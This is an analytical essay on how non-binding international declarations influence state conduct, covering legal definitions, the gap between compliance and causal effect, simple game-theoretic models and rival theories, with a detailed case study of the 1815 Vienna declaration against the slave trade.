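# How non-binding international declarations shape norms before enforcement exists

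## What a non-binding declaration is, and what would count as an effect

A non-binding international declaration is a text in which states, sometimes together with companies, jointly express a principle or an intention without making it a legal duty. Governments have adopted such texts for at least two centuries, on subjects from slavery to the use of outer space, often when nobody could punish a state that ignored them. Whether and how these texts change what states do is an open question.

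An early example is the Congress of Vienna's *Déclaration des huit Cours, relative à l'abolition universelle de la traite* (1815, online edition 2019). On 8 February 1815, at the conference that settled Europe after the Napoleonic wars, representatives of Austria, Britain, France, Portugal, Prussia, Russia, Spain and Sweden jointly condemned the African slave trade as repugnant to humanity and universal morality. They let each power decide when to end its own trade and left a common end date to later negotiation. Oxford University Press's *Vienna and the abolition of the slave trade* (2015) finds no concrete obligation in the text beyond a commitment to start those negotiations, yet credits the declaration with bringing abolition into general international law as a principle. Both findings can be right, because a declaration can influence later law even if it obliges its signatories to do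 very little.

### Treaties, declarations, resolutions and company pledges

A treaty is an agreement that its parties accept as legally binding. It can be hard to tell a treaty from a declaration, and the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that clarifies and develops international law, is still working on the distinction. Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, presented a provisional definition of a non-binding agreement in *Non-legally binding international agreements*: a written agreement between states, international organisations or both which "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The participants' common intention determines whether an agreement is binding. A clause stating that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, but the committee would not treat it as conclusive, because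 other provisions might contradict it. Where there is no such clause, lawyers have to weigh all the signs of intention together, and the Commission has not yet settled what those signs are. The title of a text is not conclusive either, and Fife cited a dispute between Somalia and Kenya in which the International Court of Justice looked beyond the label "memorandum of understanding".

The 1815 text on the slave trade would be a fair test for the committee. It belongs with the declarations, because a promise to stop at a date of one's own choosing is very hard to break. But its signatories called it a reciprocal engagement that they would consider fulfilled only when it had completely succeeded, and Oxford University Press lists it among the treaties of Vienna.

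A resolution of the UN General Assembly comes about differently, by a vote of the whole membership. The Assembly can study, discuss and recommend. Its resolutions on how states should behave therefore remain recommendations, as Shelton (2008), in *Soft Law*, explains, whether the Assembly calls them declarations, guidelines or charters. The choice of name still carries a signal. The UN's legal office advised in 1962 that "declaration" suited rare occasions and principles of lasting importance, and the Institut de Droit International (1987) took the same line: the word may add emphasis, and it leaves the legal status where it was. (The Security Council is another matter, since it can adopt decisions that bind member states.)

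The Commission's definition excludes companies' voluntary commitments because the drafting committee deliberately left out private entities. But companies and states sometimes make promises in the same document. For example, the United States and Britain negotiated the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights with oil companies, including BP and Royal Dutch/Shell, and with campaigning groups such as Amnesty.

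Lawyers often class non-binding declarations as "soft law", meaning written international standards that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Shelton uses the term for convenience but considers it a misnomer, because negotiators know whether they are making law. Other scholars see a continuum from full obligation to complete freedom. A norm, by contrast, is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, written or not. A declaration may record an existing norm or propose a new one. It may also hide the lack of one, since Shelton notes that governments under public pressure sometimes choose a soft text to appear to respond while committing themselves to little.

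A non-binding declaration can still be enforced, because enforcement is a consequence that others impose on a state or company for breaking a rule, and the rule need not be law. A government can recall its ambassador or cut off aid over a broken declaration much as it would over a broken treaty. A binding text, in turn, does not always create a firm duty. *Commitment and Compliance* (de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons, 1999), which summarizes findings that Shelton presented from a three-year project of the American Society of International Law, sets out a grid that separates legal form from content. The grid classes a binding text with very weak obligations as merely hortatory, and a non-binding text with definite standards as a political or moral commitment.

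Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether states or companies are keeping a promise, and it can happen without enforcement. For example, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development supervised the implementation of Agenda 21, a non-binding plan of action that states adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992.

### How a declaration can become law

Many declarations are early steps toward a treaty. In human rights, according to Shelton, a non-binding declaration came before nearly every recent global convention, and the drafters of almost all human rights treaties invoked the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as a forerunner. In environmental law, states repeated a principle from the Stockholm Declaration almost word for word in the Rio Declaration, and it also appears in Article 3 of the Convention on Biological Diversity. But a treaty may never follow. Governments spent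 twenty years negotiating the General Assembly's 1981 declaration against religious intolerance, and objections by some states to a few of its provisions have largely blocked a treaty on the subject. Even when there is a treaty, it may add little. An additional article to the peace treaty of November 1815 between Britain and France, printed in The Gazette, was binding in form but committed them only to renew their joint efforts for the principles they had proclaimed at Vienna.

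Norms can become binding without a treaty through customary international law, which consists of rules that bind because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Under the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a lawyer has to separately establish a general practice that is widespread, representative and consistent, and its acceptance as law (*opinio juris*). The practice doesn't have to have lasted for any minimum period. A resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can be evidence of one or contribute to its development. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting.

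Sources disagree about how much weight a resolution deserves in this process. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft Law* goes furthest, suggesting that a precise resolution with a large majority behind it may count as legally binding even if nobody can enforce it. The Institut de Droit International was more careful, holding that a resolution declaring existing law, if adopted without a negative vote or an abstention, creates a rebuttable presumption that it states the law correctly. The Assembly's conclusions are the safer guide because they require practice as well as votes, though they are themselves an annex to a resolution, in which the Assembly "took note" of them. Even so, they count verbal acts and conduct in connection with resolutions as forms of practice, so statements can contribute much to the making of custom. On Shelton's account, this happened with the law of outer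 space, where many states helped to draft and adopt the founding declaration when only two were active there.

National parliaments can also write a declaration's standards into law. The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are non-binding, describe how companies should look for and address human rights harms connected with their business. France passed a law on corporate vigilance in 2017, and Germany passed one on supply chains in 2021. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, attributes the move towards legislation to many companies' slow response to the voluntary standard and to revulsion at reports of abuse.

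Finally, a declaration may acquire legal force as an interpretation of a treaty already in force. People have argued for decades about whether the Universal Declaration has done so. It binds all UN members if it is an authoritative interpretation of the human rights provisions in the UN Charter, and non-members too if it has become custom. If it is neither, it binds nobody. The United Nations Special Rapporteur on non-binding agreements similarly cautioned at the start of his first report to the Commission that an agreement without binding force may still have legal effects.

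### Four outcomes that need separate evidence

A claim that a declaration "mattered" can refer to any of four outcomes: governments and others repeat its words, governments change their policy, states or companies change their conduct, or lawmakers turn it into law. None of these guarantees the next. The French and German statutes are evidence that law was made, but not yet that anything changed in factories.

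The Global Reporting Initiative, a voluntary scheme for companies' environmental reporting, shows how much more widely guidelines can be used than fully followed. According to Shelton, 416 companies had published reports that followed its guidelines in whole or in part by March 2004, but only 18, about 4 per cent, reported full accordance, and those 18 had assessed themselves. Shelton also reports that policies converged towards the common objectives of the European Union's social policy guidelines in the programme's first five years, although the guidelines carry no formal sanctions. Showing an effect on living standards would require separate evidence. The clearest example of an effect on conduct is in fishing with driftnets, the long drifting "walls of death" that the General Assembly acted against between 1989 and 1992, where de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons record high compliance.

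### Compliance is not effect

Compliance is conduct that matches what a state promised, whatever the cause. Effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the declaration. Suppose ten states sign a declaration. Seven of them already met its terms, and afterwards nine do, including the original seven. Compliance is 90 per cent, but at most two states changed their conduct because of the declaration, and perhaps neither did, if both were about to change anyway.

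The before-and-after count can also miss an effect. Two of the original seven might have been on the point of lapsing, and the declaration might have held them in place. The same 90 per cent is compatible with very different effects:

| Without the declaration | With the declaration | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine states would have behaved as promised | Nine do | 90% | None |
| Seven would have | Nine do | 90% | Two more states |
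| Five would have, because two of the seven lapse | Nine do | 90% | Four more states |
| All ten would have, under a binding rule | Nine do | 90% | One state fewer |

The last row describes what critics fear when they argue that voluntary schemes merely delay necessary regulation. If they are right, a declaration can do harm even if its signatories follow it almost perfectly.

Poor compliance does not prove that a text failed. Shelton finds some evidence that states comply less with non-binding norms, but adds that such texts are likely to be more demanding than a treaty would be, so their overall impact may still be greater. Suppose every party to a treaty makes exactly the 10 per cent cut it requires in some harmful practice, while every signatory to a declaration with a 50 per cent target makes a 30 per cent cut. None of the signatories has complied with the declaration, but they have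 cut the practice by three times as much as the treaty parties. Whether either text caused the cuts is a separate question.

### Why effects are hard to measure

Nobody can observe the outcomes in the column headed "without the declaration". Researchers have to estimate them, usually by looking at the same states earlier or at states that did not sign, and both comparisons can mislead.

One reason is selection, since governments tend to sign declarations that call for what they already intend to do. The signatories of 1815 recorded in the text that several European governments had already resolved to stop the slave trade, and Britain had outlawed it for its subjects in 1807, so it would be wrong to credit the declaration with Britain's abstention. Other states may decline to sign because they expect to continue the practice, and a comparison between the two groups then measures their prior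 intentions.

Banking provides indirect evidence of similar selection. Shelton reports a study of 107 countries in which those that implemented the Basel Accord, a non-binding standard on the capital that banks should hold, were richer, more democratic and less corrupt than the rest. The evidence is indirect because the study concerns implementation rather than signature. Still, anyone who found sounder banks in those countries would have to ask how much wealth and good government had contributed.

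Campaigns, state power and economic interests also act at the same time as a declaration, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Public pressure that drives ministers to sign may also drive them to legislate. A strong state may press a weaker one to sign and then to comply, and the practice may be becoming less profitable over the same period. The French and German laws took a method from the Guiding Principles, but much of the motive came from the scandals, and it is difficult to say what either would have achieved alone.

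Comparing declarations with one another has the same problem. The findings that de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons summarise include better compliance where duties were specific, where someone monitored them, and where more states agreed that the problem needed addressing. Selection would produce the last of these patterns. It may also explain the other two, since a government that means to keep a promise has less reason to resist precise wording or inspection. The findings are therefore useful for predicting which promises states will keep, but much less useful for showing that a promise changed what a state did.

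No single kind of evidence overcomes all of these difficulties. Theory can specify how an unenforced promise might work. Researchers can use archives and shipping records to follow one declaration closely over decades. Comparisons of later declarations and statistical studies cover more cases in less detail. Researchers can also assign pledges at random in experiments, though mostly to people rather than states. Finally, they have a short, recent record on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The effect of promises about these technologies depends heavily on what outsiders can verify before anyone can enforce them.

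## Theories of why an unenforced promise might matter

A government that signs a declaration remains legally free to ignore it. If the declaration changes the government's conduct anyway, it must do so by altering something the government weighs, such as what it expects other states to do or what it would lose by breaking its word. Scholars have proposed several ways this could happen. Others think it rarely does, or that declarations do harm by taking the place of law.

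### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. One such campaigner was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

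Once a critical number of states has adopted the norm, a "cascade" may begin. The early adopters press other states to follow, using praise, criticism and sometimes material rewards or sanctions. Governments may join during the cascade even without a campaign at home. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest they do so to appear legitimate, to fit in with their peers, or because their leaders want to be well regarded. In the final stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and hardly discuss it.

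Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but only twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, and such pressure was no longer necessary. The first twenty were about a third of all countries in 1930, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat a third as the rough minimum for a cascade. They find a similar pattern with anti-personnel landmines. By May 1997, 60 countries, about a third of the total, supported a ban, and they count 124 behind the Ottawa treaty that December.

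Which states join also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, so a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to the ban. Britain and France, which produced mines, decided to support the treaty in mid-1997, and this may have helped set off the cascade. But the United States refused to join, which shows that a cascade can happen without every critical state.

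A declaration could help a norm spread because its text can clarify what the norm is and what counts as a violation, and its list of signatories shows the remaining governments how many others have accepted it. Finnemore and Sikkink think most norms must become part of international rules or organisations before they can cascade, or spread rapidly among states, although women's suffrage did not.

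The theory is better at describing cascades than at predicting them. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict where it will. The one-third figure comes from looking back at norms that spread, and many never do. Generalising from suffrage to weapons is also risky. A country that gave women the vote lost nothing if its neighbours did not, but a country that gives up a weapon may be in danger if its rival keeps it, even if sixty other countries have signed.

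### When a promise changes what others expect

Two simple games show when this danger rules out restraint. In both, each of two states decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back from developing a weapon or race for it. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's mirror them. The games differ only in the payoff from racing alone.

| This state's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
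|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |

In the assurance game, a state gets 4 if both states show restraint, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone shows restraint. Let *p* be the probability that the other state restrains. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice if *p* is greater than 2/3. A state that puts *p* at 1/2 will race, because racing yields 2.5 and restraint only 2, even though it would prefer both states to hold back. If a declaration raises its estimate to 0.8, restraint yields 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the state holds back without any enforcement.

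In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races alone gets 5. If *p* is the probability that the other state will not race, the expected value of racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. The state will therefore race even if it is certain that the other will not, so a declaration that affects only expectations is useless.

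The declaration also has to be credible, which is a problem even in the assurance game. A state that intends to race still wants the other to show restraint, because its own payoff is then 3 rather than 2. It therefore has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do.

Governments may not know which game they are playing. Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law* that a state may be unable to observe its partners' payoffs, and may want a treaty as insurance in case it turns out to be in a prisoner's dilemma. With the numbers above, a state with the assurance payoffs will race if there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, however sincere the declaration. Such a rival never restrains, so *p* must be below 2/3.

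Unenforced texts work best when nobody gains by departing from them. Guzman and Meyer cite the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, under which 27 members harmonise their inspections of ships for safety and pollution. They also cite the Olympic Games, since countries that lose the bidding do not stage rival games. But they consider such cases the least interesting for studying compliance, because almost any way of settling the matter would work. Declarations usually differ from these cases because they condemn practices that somebody profits from.

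### What it costs to break a promise

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state will restrain itself only if racing while others hold back becomes less attractive. Suppose it would gain *g* by breaking its promise, others would notice the breach with probability *q*, and it would lose *c* if they did. It does better to keep the promise if *q* × *c* > *g*. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 30, *q* must exceed 1/3. If others would notice only one breach in five, the loss would have to exceed 50.

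An expected loss of this kind can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a credible declaration can help. For example, if a state that races alone can expect to lose 2 as a result, its payoff falls from 5 to 3.

This calculation assumes that governments weigh average gains and losses and have no special fear of a bad outcome. Guzman and Meyer defend the assumption by arguing that a state's thousands of commitments spread its risk, much as a varied portfolio does for an investor. Their argument is less convincing for a weapon that might decide a war.

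Guzman and Meyer trace the cost of a breach to reciprocity, retaliation and reputation:

- Reciprocity means that the other side stops complying too. The United States never ratified the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union, which President Carter signed in 1979. President Reagan nevertheless announced that his country would observe its limits for as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides followed its rules for several years. Reciprocity is much weaker in human rights, since a government that passes retroactive criminal laws would hardly care if others did the same to their own citizens. It is also weak in large groups, which will not abandon an environmental agreement because one small country cheats.
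- Retaliation is a punishment such as a trade sanction. It costs the punisher as well, so each state would rather leave it to somebody else.
- Reputation matters because a state that breaks its word will find it harder to get concessions in return for its next promise. But third parties often cannot see what happened, or cannot tell who was at fault.

The last point is about *q*, which verification can raise even if nobody can enforce the promise.

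### Why states choose informal texts

States often choose non-binding promises, which carry a smaller penalty for breach than treaties do. This seems odd if penalties are what make states keep their promises. Guzman and Meyer share the usual view that a non-binding text influences conduct less than a treaty with the same content. They offer four explanations for why states still choose such texts, one of which is that international penalties destroy value. In a contract dispute between two companies, damages move money from one to the other. But if Russia broke an arms agreement with the United States, Russia's reputation would suffer around the world, and the United States would not gain what Russia had lost.

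A treaty therefore deters more breaches than a declaration, but each breach causes the states a larger combined loss. Suppose two states put the chance of a breach at 20 per cent under a declaration and 15 per cent under a treaty, and their combined loss from a breach would be 10 units under the declaration and 20 under the treaty. Their expected loss is 2 units with the declaration and 3 with the treaty, so they do better with the declaration even though they are more likely to break it.

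States may also be unsure whether a rule will suit them in ten years, and a non-binding text is easier to revise or abandon. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) treat softness as a matter of degree that depends on how binding and precise a text is and how much authority it gives to third parties. A government might accept precise wording that is not binding, or a binding text so vague that it rules out very little.

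Lipson (1991) argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that treaties make promises more credible by staking a country's reputation on them, and that informal agreements are useful because they stake it less clearly. States can conclude them quickly and quietly, avoid the obstacles of ratification, and renounce them later. Guzman and Meyer doubt that ratification matters so much. Authoritarian governments rarely have a legislature that can block a treaty, and even American presidents can conclude many binding agreements without the Senate's consent.

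Lipson's explanation fits private bargains, such as the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis, better than it fits public declarations. Governments that jointly condemn a practice in public want people to notice. They can still back out, but they give up the advantage of keeping the agreement quiet, which suggests that publicity is part of why such declarations matter.

### Caught by one's own words

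People who argue in public can seldom justify a proposal by saying that it suits them. They look for reasons that others might accept, and may later have to stand by those reasons when they have become inconvenient. The political theorist Jon Elster examined this behaviour, including how negotiators disguise their threats, in *Strategic Uses of Argument* (1995). *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* applies his idea of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy" to the assembly that wrote Italy's post-war constitution, and treats principled argument, even when insincere, as a way out of deadlock.

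Frank Schimmelfennig developed a similar idea into a theory of relations between states, which he called "rhetorical action". In this theory, a government professes a principle, perhaps because doing so requires nothing of it at the time. When its interests later conflict with that principle, other governments point out the contradiction in public, and it must either give way or lose credibility with states whose good opinion it values. Schimmelfennig expects this shaming to silence opponents rather than persuade them.

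He used the theory to explain why the European Union agreed to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe. During the Cold War, western leaders often spoke of uniting the whole continent, which committed them to little because the Soviet bloc made unification impossible. After 1989 the new democracies asked for membership and quoted these statements back to them. France was reluctant, but found the principle hard to reject openly. In 1991 it signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that supported their hopes of joining, and Hungary's prime minister declared in response that he trusted the French president's word. The Union opened accession negotiations with a first group of five countries in March 1998.

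This is good evidence about what governments said, but weaker evidence about why they gave in. Schimmelfennig could not consult internal records and relied heavily on the absence of open opposition. Some governments may have kept quiet because they expected membership to be many years away, and they still bargained hard over minor trade concessions. Governments can also evade a principle without renouncing it. France, for example, argued that the Community should deepen its own integration before it dealt with enlargement. A vague declaration leaves more room for such arguments than a precise one.

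Entrapment also depends on an audience the government cares about. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, a set of short assessments to which Schimmelfennig responds, finds strong overall support for the theory but cautions that it may have limits where issues become politicised or where populist, non-liberal forces compete for support. A leader who wins votes by defying foreign critics may welcome being accused of hypocrisy.

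### Pressure from inside the country

The audience for a declaration may be domestic. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that campaigners with a minority position often use international norms to strengthen their case in domestic debates. A declaration lets them argue that the government has already accepted the principle and should now act on it, which is easier than arguing for the principle from scratch. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) described a less direct route, the "boomerang", for groups whose government will not listen. These groups pass information to allies abroad, who persuade other governments or international organisations to put pressure on that government.

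Keck and Sikkink argued that campaigns to change norms do best when they concern legal equality of opportunity, or bodily harm to vulnerable people that can be traced to its cause in a few steps. This might explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, did not. The political scientist Richard Price was sceptical of such explanations, pointing out that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that states have never prohibited.

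Beth Simmons (2009) made a related argument about human rights treaties and tested it statistically. She argued that ratification can put an issue on the national agenda, give people grounds to sue, and encourage them to organise. A declaration could also put an issue on the agenda and encourage people to organise, but it gives them much weaker grounds to sue. Perhaps for this reason, campaigners tend to demand binding agreements. Guzman and Meyer reply that campaigners may sometimes be better off with a non-binding text, because governments will promise more in it.

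Domestic pressure depends on people being free to apply it. A minister who breaks a public promise risks more in a country with an independent press and competitive elections than in one where the government's critics are in prison. If two rival states sign the same declaration, it may therefore constrain only one of them, and the other will know this.

### Cheap talk and easy promises

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make or go back on without penalty. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American legal scholars, argue that states follow international rules when it suits their interests, and that the language of law and morality adds little pressure of its own. They accept that talk can help states coordinate, as with ship inspections, but doubt that it can hold a government to a promise it would rather break.

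The assurance game shows why a long list of signatures may mean little. Suppose that half of all governments sincerely intend to restrain themselves. If all the insincere ones sign too, a signature reveals nothing about a government's intentions, and *p* stays at 1/2, below the 2/3 needed for restraint. If only a third of the insincere governments sign, three quarters of the signatories are sincere, and a signature raises *p* to 3/4. A declaration is therefore informative only if it deters some insincere governments from signing. The prospect of embarrassment might deter them, as might a duty to report or allow inspections. But if refusing to sign looks bad and signing carries no burden, almost every government will sign.

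George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued that high compliance with treaties is often due to how little the treaties require. They also argued that agreements requiring large changes need stronger enforcement, because states have more to gain by cheating. In the terms used above, if the expected cost of a breach is 10, states will keep a promise when breaking it would gain them up to 10. They will break more demanding promises or, more likely, never make them.

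Unenforced promises can still have an effect under this argument. A state that would gain 8 by breaking its promise, but keeps it because it would lose 10, has changed its conduct. The promise has no effect only if the state had nothing to gain by breaking it. The argument does imply a limit on what a declaration can achieve, and that limit is probably lowest for the practices that great powers value most. There is also reason to be cautious about treating any agreement as unenforced. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found that the fear of punishment helped to keep some US–Soviet arms control agreements in place, even though the treaties had no formal enforcement provisions.

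### Declarations that replace binding law

A declaration might also make matters worse. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), argues that governments have issued so many unenforced declarations on AI that each new one has less influence, which he compares to printing money. Unlike the boy's lies about the wolf in Aesop's fable, Floridi thinks the warnings about AI are true, but people stop responding because they have learned that no action will follow.

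He describes three processes that reinforce one another. Audiences tire of hearing every summit called historic. Their distrust of empty declarations spreads to other institutions. Powerful states and companies still have the same incentives, so they help draft the declarations, which commits them to nothing, and carry on much as before.

According to the displacement argument, a non-binding declaration can do harm by making binding law less likely. Campaigners have limited time and political capital, and they use some of it to draft principles instead of pressing for law. Politicians can then point to that work when asked to regulate, while much of the public assumes that somebody is in charge. The size of the harm depends on what would have happened without the declaration. Suppose that a declaration reduces a harmful practice by 5 per cent and that a treaty would reduce it by a further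 50. The declaration does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of the treaty by more than 10 percentage points. If the great powers would never have accepted a treaty, the declaration causes no harm of this kind.

Floridi objects only to some soft law. He distinguishes "iterative" texts, which lead towards binding rules, from "substitutive" ones, which take the place of such rules. Decades of non-binding frameworks shaped the European Union's data protection law, for example. He proposes four signs that a text is iterative: a sunset or review clause, an explicit timetable for a binding instrument, specific responsibilities for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. A text with none of these is "almost certainly substitutive".

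That seems too strong. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has none of these features, yet the drafters of almost every later human rights treaty drew on it. They may be more useful for judging how seriously governments take a text when they sign it than for predicting how others will use it.

Floridi's paper is conceptual and contains no new data on whether AI declarations have displaced law. His main precedent is the technology industry between 2004 and 2019, when companies adopted one voluntary code after another and, in his view, none really changed how they behaved at the top. He advised or belonged to several of the initiatives he criticises. But this history ended in binding European laws, so it is better evidence that voluntary promises can delay regulation than that they prevent it. He says that evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely would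 prove him wrong.

### What each theory predicts

High compliance is consistent with nearly all of these theories, so telling them apart requires other evidence. If late adopters had no domestic campaign for the declaration, that supports the cascade theory over the domestic pressure theory. If governments sign and then break the promise where no one is monitoring them, concern for reputation explains their behavior better than acceptance of the norm does.

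| Theory | What researchers should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Norm life cycle | Adoption speeds up after about a third of states have joined, including some critical ones. Late adopters act even without a campaign at home. |
| Coordination | States restrain themselves once they believe that their rivals will, provided that racing alone pays less than mutual restraint. |
| Reciprocity and reputation | Breaches are most common where others are unlikely to notice or the gain is large. Some states stop complying when a rival does. |
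| Entrapment | Governments that professed the principle stop opposing it openly, and give way when critics quote their words. Those that never professed it respond less. |
| Domestic pressure | Campaigners cite the text against their own government, and conduct changes most where they can organise freely. |
| Cheap talk | Signatories behave no differently from similar states that did not sign. |
| Easy promises | Most signatories already behaved as the text requires. Compliance falls as promises become more demanding. |
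| Displacement | Governments cite declarations as a reason to refuse binding rules, and such rules become less likely as declarations multiply. |

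## How a petition campaign led to the declaration of 1815

The 1815 declaration against the slave trade is a good case for testing these theories, because ministers discussed it in letters that survive and the campaign behind it left a record in Parliament. The campaigners, mostly British, wanted a ban with a date. Instead, eight powers adopted a statement of principle at Vienna after months of British offers and threats.

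### Parliament and the peace with France

Britain at first acted alone. Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves with France and its allies in 1806, then banned the slave trade generally in 1807. Some politicians would have preferred to secure other nations' agreement first. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the House of Lords on 5 May 1814 recalled the abolitionists' reply that other governments would have told Britain to try the experiment itself before proposing a general scheme.

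The war with France then suppressed much of the foreign slave trade. According to Oxford University Press, the British navy used its wartime rights to stop enemy and neutral slave ships. Peace would end those rights and reopen the sea to French merchants.

On 2 May 1814, with Napoleon defeated, William Wilberforce, the leader of the abolitionists in Parliament, asked the House of Commons to urge the government to seek the immediate and universal abolition of the slave trade. Hansard's *Slave Trade* records that the Chancellor of the Exchequer gave the motion his "most cordial concurrence", and leading opposition members supported it too. The motion cited ministers' promises in 1806 and 1810 to work for a European convention. Ministers had already secured Sweden's agreement to help and, in the peace treaty of January 1814, Denmark's promise to ban its subjects from the trade. An international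 ban was therefore government policy before the mass petition of that summer.

The peace with France, signed in Paris on 30 May 1814, fell well short of abolishing the slave trade. In a separate article, France promised to join Britain at the coming congress in urging every Christian power to abolish the trade. But France could continue its own trade for five more years, and Britain was returning colonies where planters would want slaves.

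### The petitions of summer 1814

On 21 June 1814, Thomas Clarkson signed a one-page circular, *You will no doubt have seen*, which drew attention to the article and suggested that people petition Parliament. *The treaty of 1817* (1981), a chapter of David Murray's history of the Cuban slave trade, counts 772 petitions with nearly a million signatures, all of which reached the House of Commons in the 34 days from 27 June.

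Forrest, in *The Congress of Vienna and the Atlantic Slave Trade*, follows the historian Brian Vick in giving more than a million signatures from some 850 communities. The signature totals are close, and the other two figures differ in what they count, one being petitions and the other places. The dates are harder to reconcile. Forrest says the abolitionists presented the signatures just before the Tsar and the King of Prussia visited London in June, but Clarkson's circular is dated 21 June and Murray's count starts on 27 June. Murray's timing seems more likely.

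Besides the five years, the petitioners objected to France recovering its forts and trading posts along 1,500 miles of African coast, where the slave trade had almost stopped and lawful commerce was beginning. A periodical of the time, now in the NCSE archive, printed resolutions making this protest.

Campaigners also addressed foreign rulers directly. *Appel aux souverains réunis à Paris*, an anonymous pamphlet by the French writer Germaine de Staël printed in London in 1814, called on Europe's sovereigns to follow Britain's example. Wilberforce published *A letter to his excellency the Prince of Talleyrand Perigord*, addressed to the French foreign minister, and obtained an audience with the Tsar.

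Few people in Britain opposed the campaign, even in Liverpool, which had been Europe's largest slaving port. Its merchants had moved into other business and now worried about French competition. According to Forrest, John Gladstone argued at a petition meeting there that France, with no British rivals in Africa, would win the European market for tropical goods. By 1814, British merchants therefore had a commercial reason to want the foreign slave trade stopped.

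### Castlereagh's offers and threats

Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, had to defend the Paris article at home and try to improve on it at Vienna. *British Diplomacy 1813-1815* (Webster, 1921) prints many of his letters from the congress to the prime minister, Lord Liverpool. Britain had offered France a colony or money to abolish the slave trade at once, and had made a similar proposal to Spain. On 25 October Castlereagh reported that the French had still not answered his official note of 8 October, although the Duke of Wellington had raised the matter repeatedly in Paris.

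Castlereagh partly blamed the campaign. He wrote that the "display of popular impatience" in England was damaging both the cause and Britain's foreign relations. Foreign nations, he said, could not believe that Britain had no colonial motive. Their cabinets knew it had none, but hoped to use the public's impatience to extract something else they wanted. He thought Britain would have been nearer its goal if the government had been free to use its ordinary influence, without everyone expecting it to obtain concessions "almost at any sacrifice".

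A demanding public can help negotiators, because they can truthfully say that they cannot settle for less. But it weakened Castlereagh's position, because the other side knew that he needed a concession and could demand more in return. His letter is not neutral evidence, however, because he also used it to complain about how coldly Parliament and the country had received his earlier efforts, which gave him a reason to find fault with the campaigners.

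In the same letter he described the beginnings of a threat. He was having evidence given to a House of Commons committee translated into French for the delegates at Vienna. He had also written a preface to prepare them for the idea that other countries might refuse colonial produce from any state that would not cooperate. A memorandum that he sent to Liverpool on 21 November set out a series of fallback positions:

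1. Seven powers that already favoured abolition, including Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, would ask France to stop at once.
2. If France refused, they would ask it to stop in three years instead of five, and immediately north of the equator.
3. If France still insisted on five years, the seven would join with France to press Spain and Portugal to accept the same limit.
4. If those two held out for eight years, the other powers would have to choose between accepting this and trying to force an earlier date.

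The boycott was part of the last step. The Spanish and Portuguese colonies grew more than they could consume, and Castlereagh was sure that closing the main European markets to this produce would stop their planters from buying more slaves. But he called the boycott an "extreme measure" and was willing to give it up for a reasonable compromise.

Castlereagh also proposed that the powers' ambassadors in London and Paris meet regularly to check whether the promises were being kept and write a joint report each year. Breaking a promise would have carried no automatic penalty, but he hoped the arrangement would also help to enforce the promises. He had a domestic purpose too, telling Liverpool that if the congress produced less than Parliament wanted, continuing the work elsewhere might "satisfy feelings" at home.

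A decision on the slave trade had to wait while the powers argued about Poland and Saxony. Castlereagh had written in October that he would rather not risk one until the main political questions were closer to being settled. On 6 February 1815 he reported agreement on all territorial matters north of the Alps. The eight powers adopted the declaration two days later.

By then the three reluctant powers had each given something up, but none had agreed to stop at once:

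| Power | What it conceded | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| France | Support for universal abolition in principle, and an end to its own trade in five years | Immediate abolition, despite the offer of a colony or money |
| Spain | An end in eight years, with partial limits at once | The five-year limit that France had accepted |
| Portugal | An end in eight years, and a treaty banning its trade north of the equator | Any immediate limit on the trade south of the equator |

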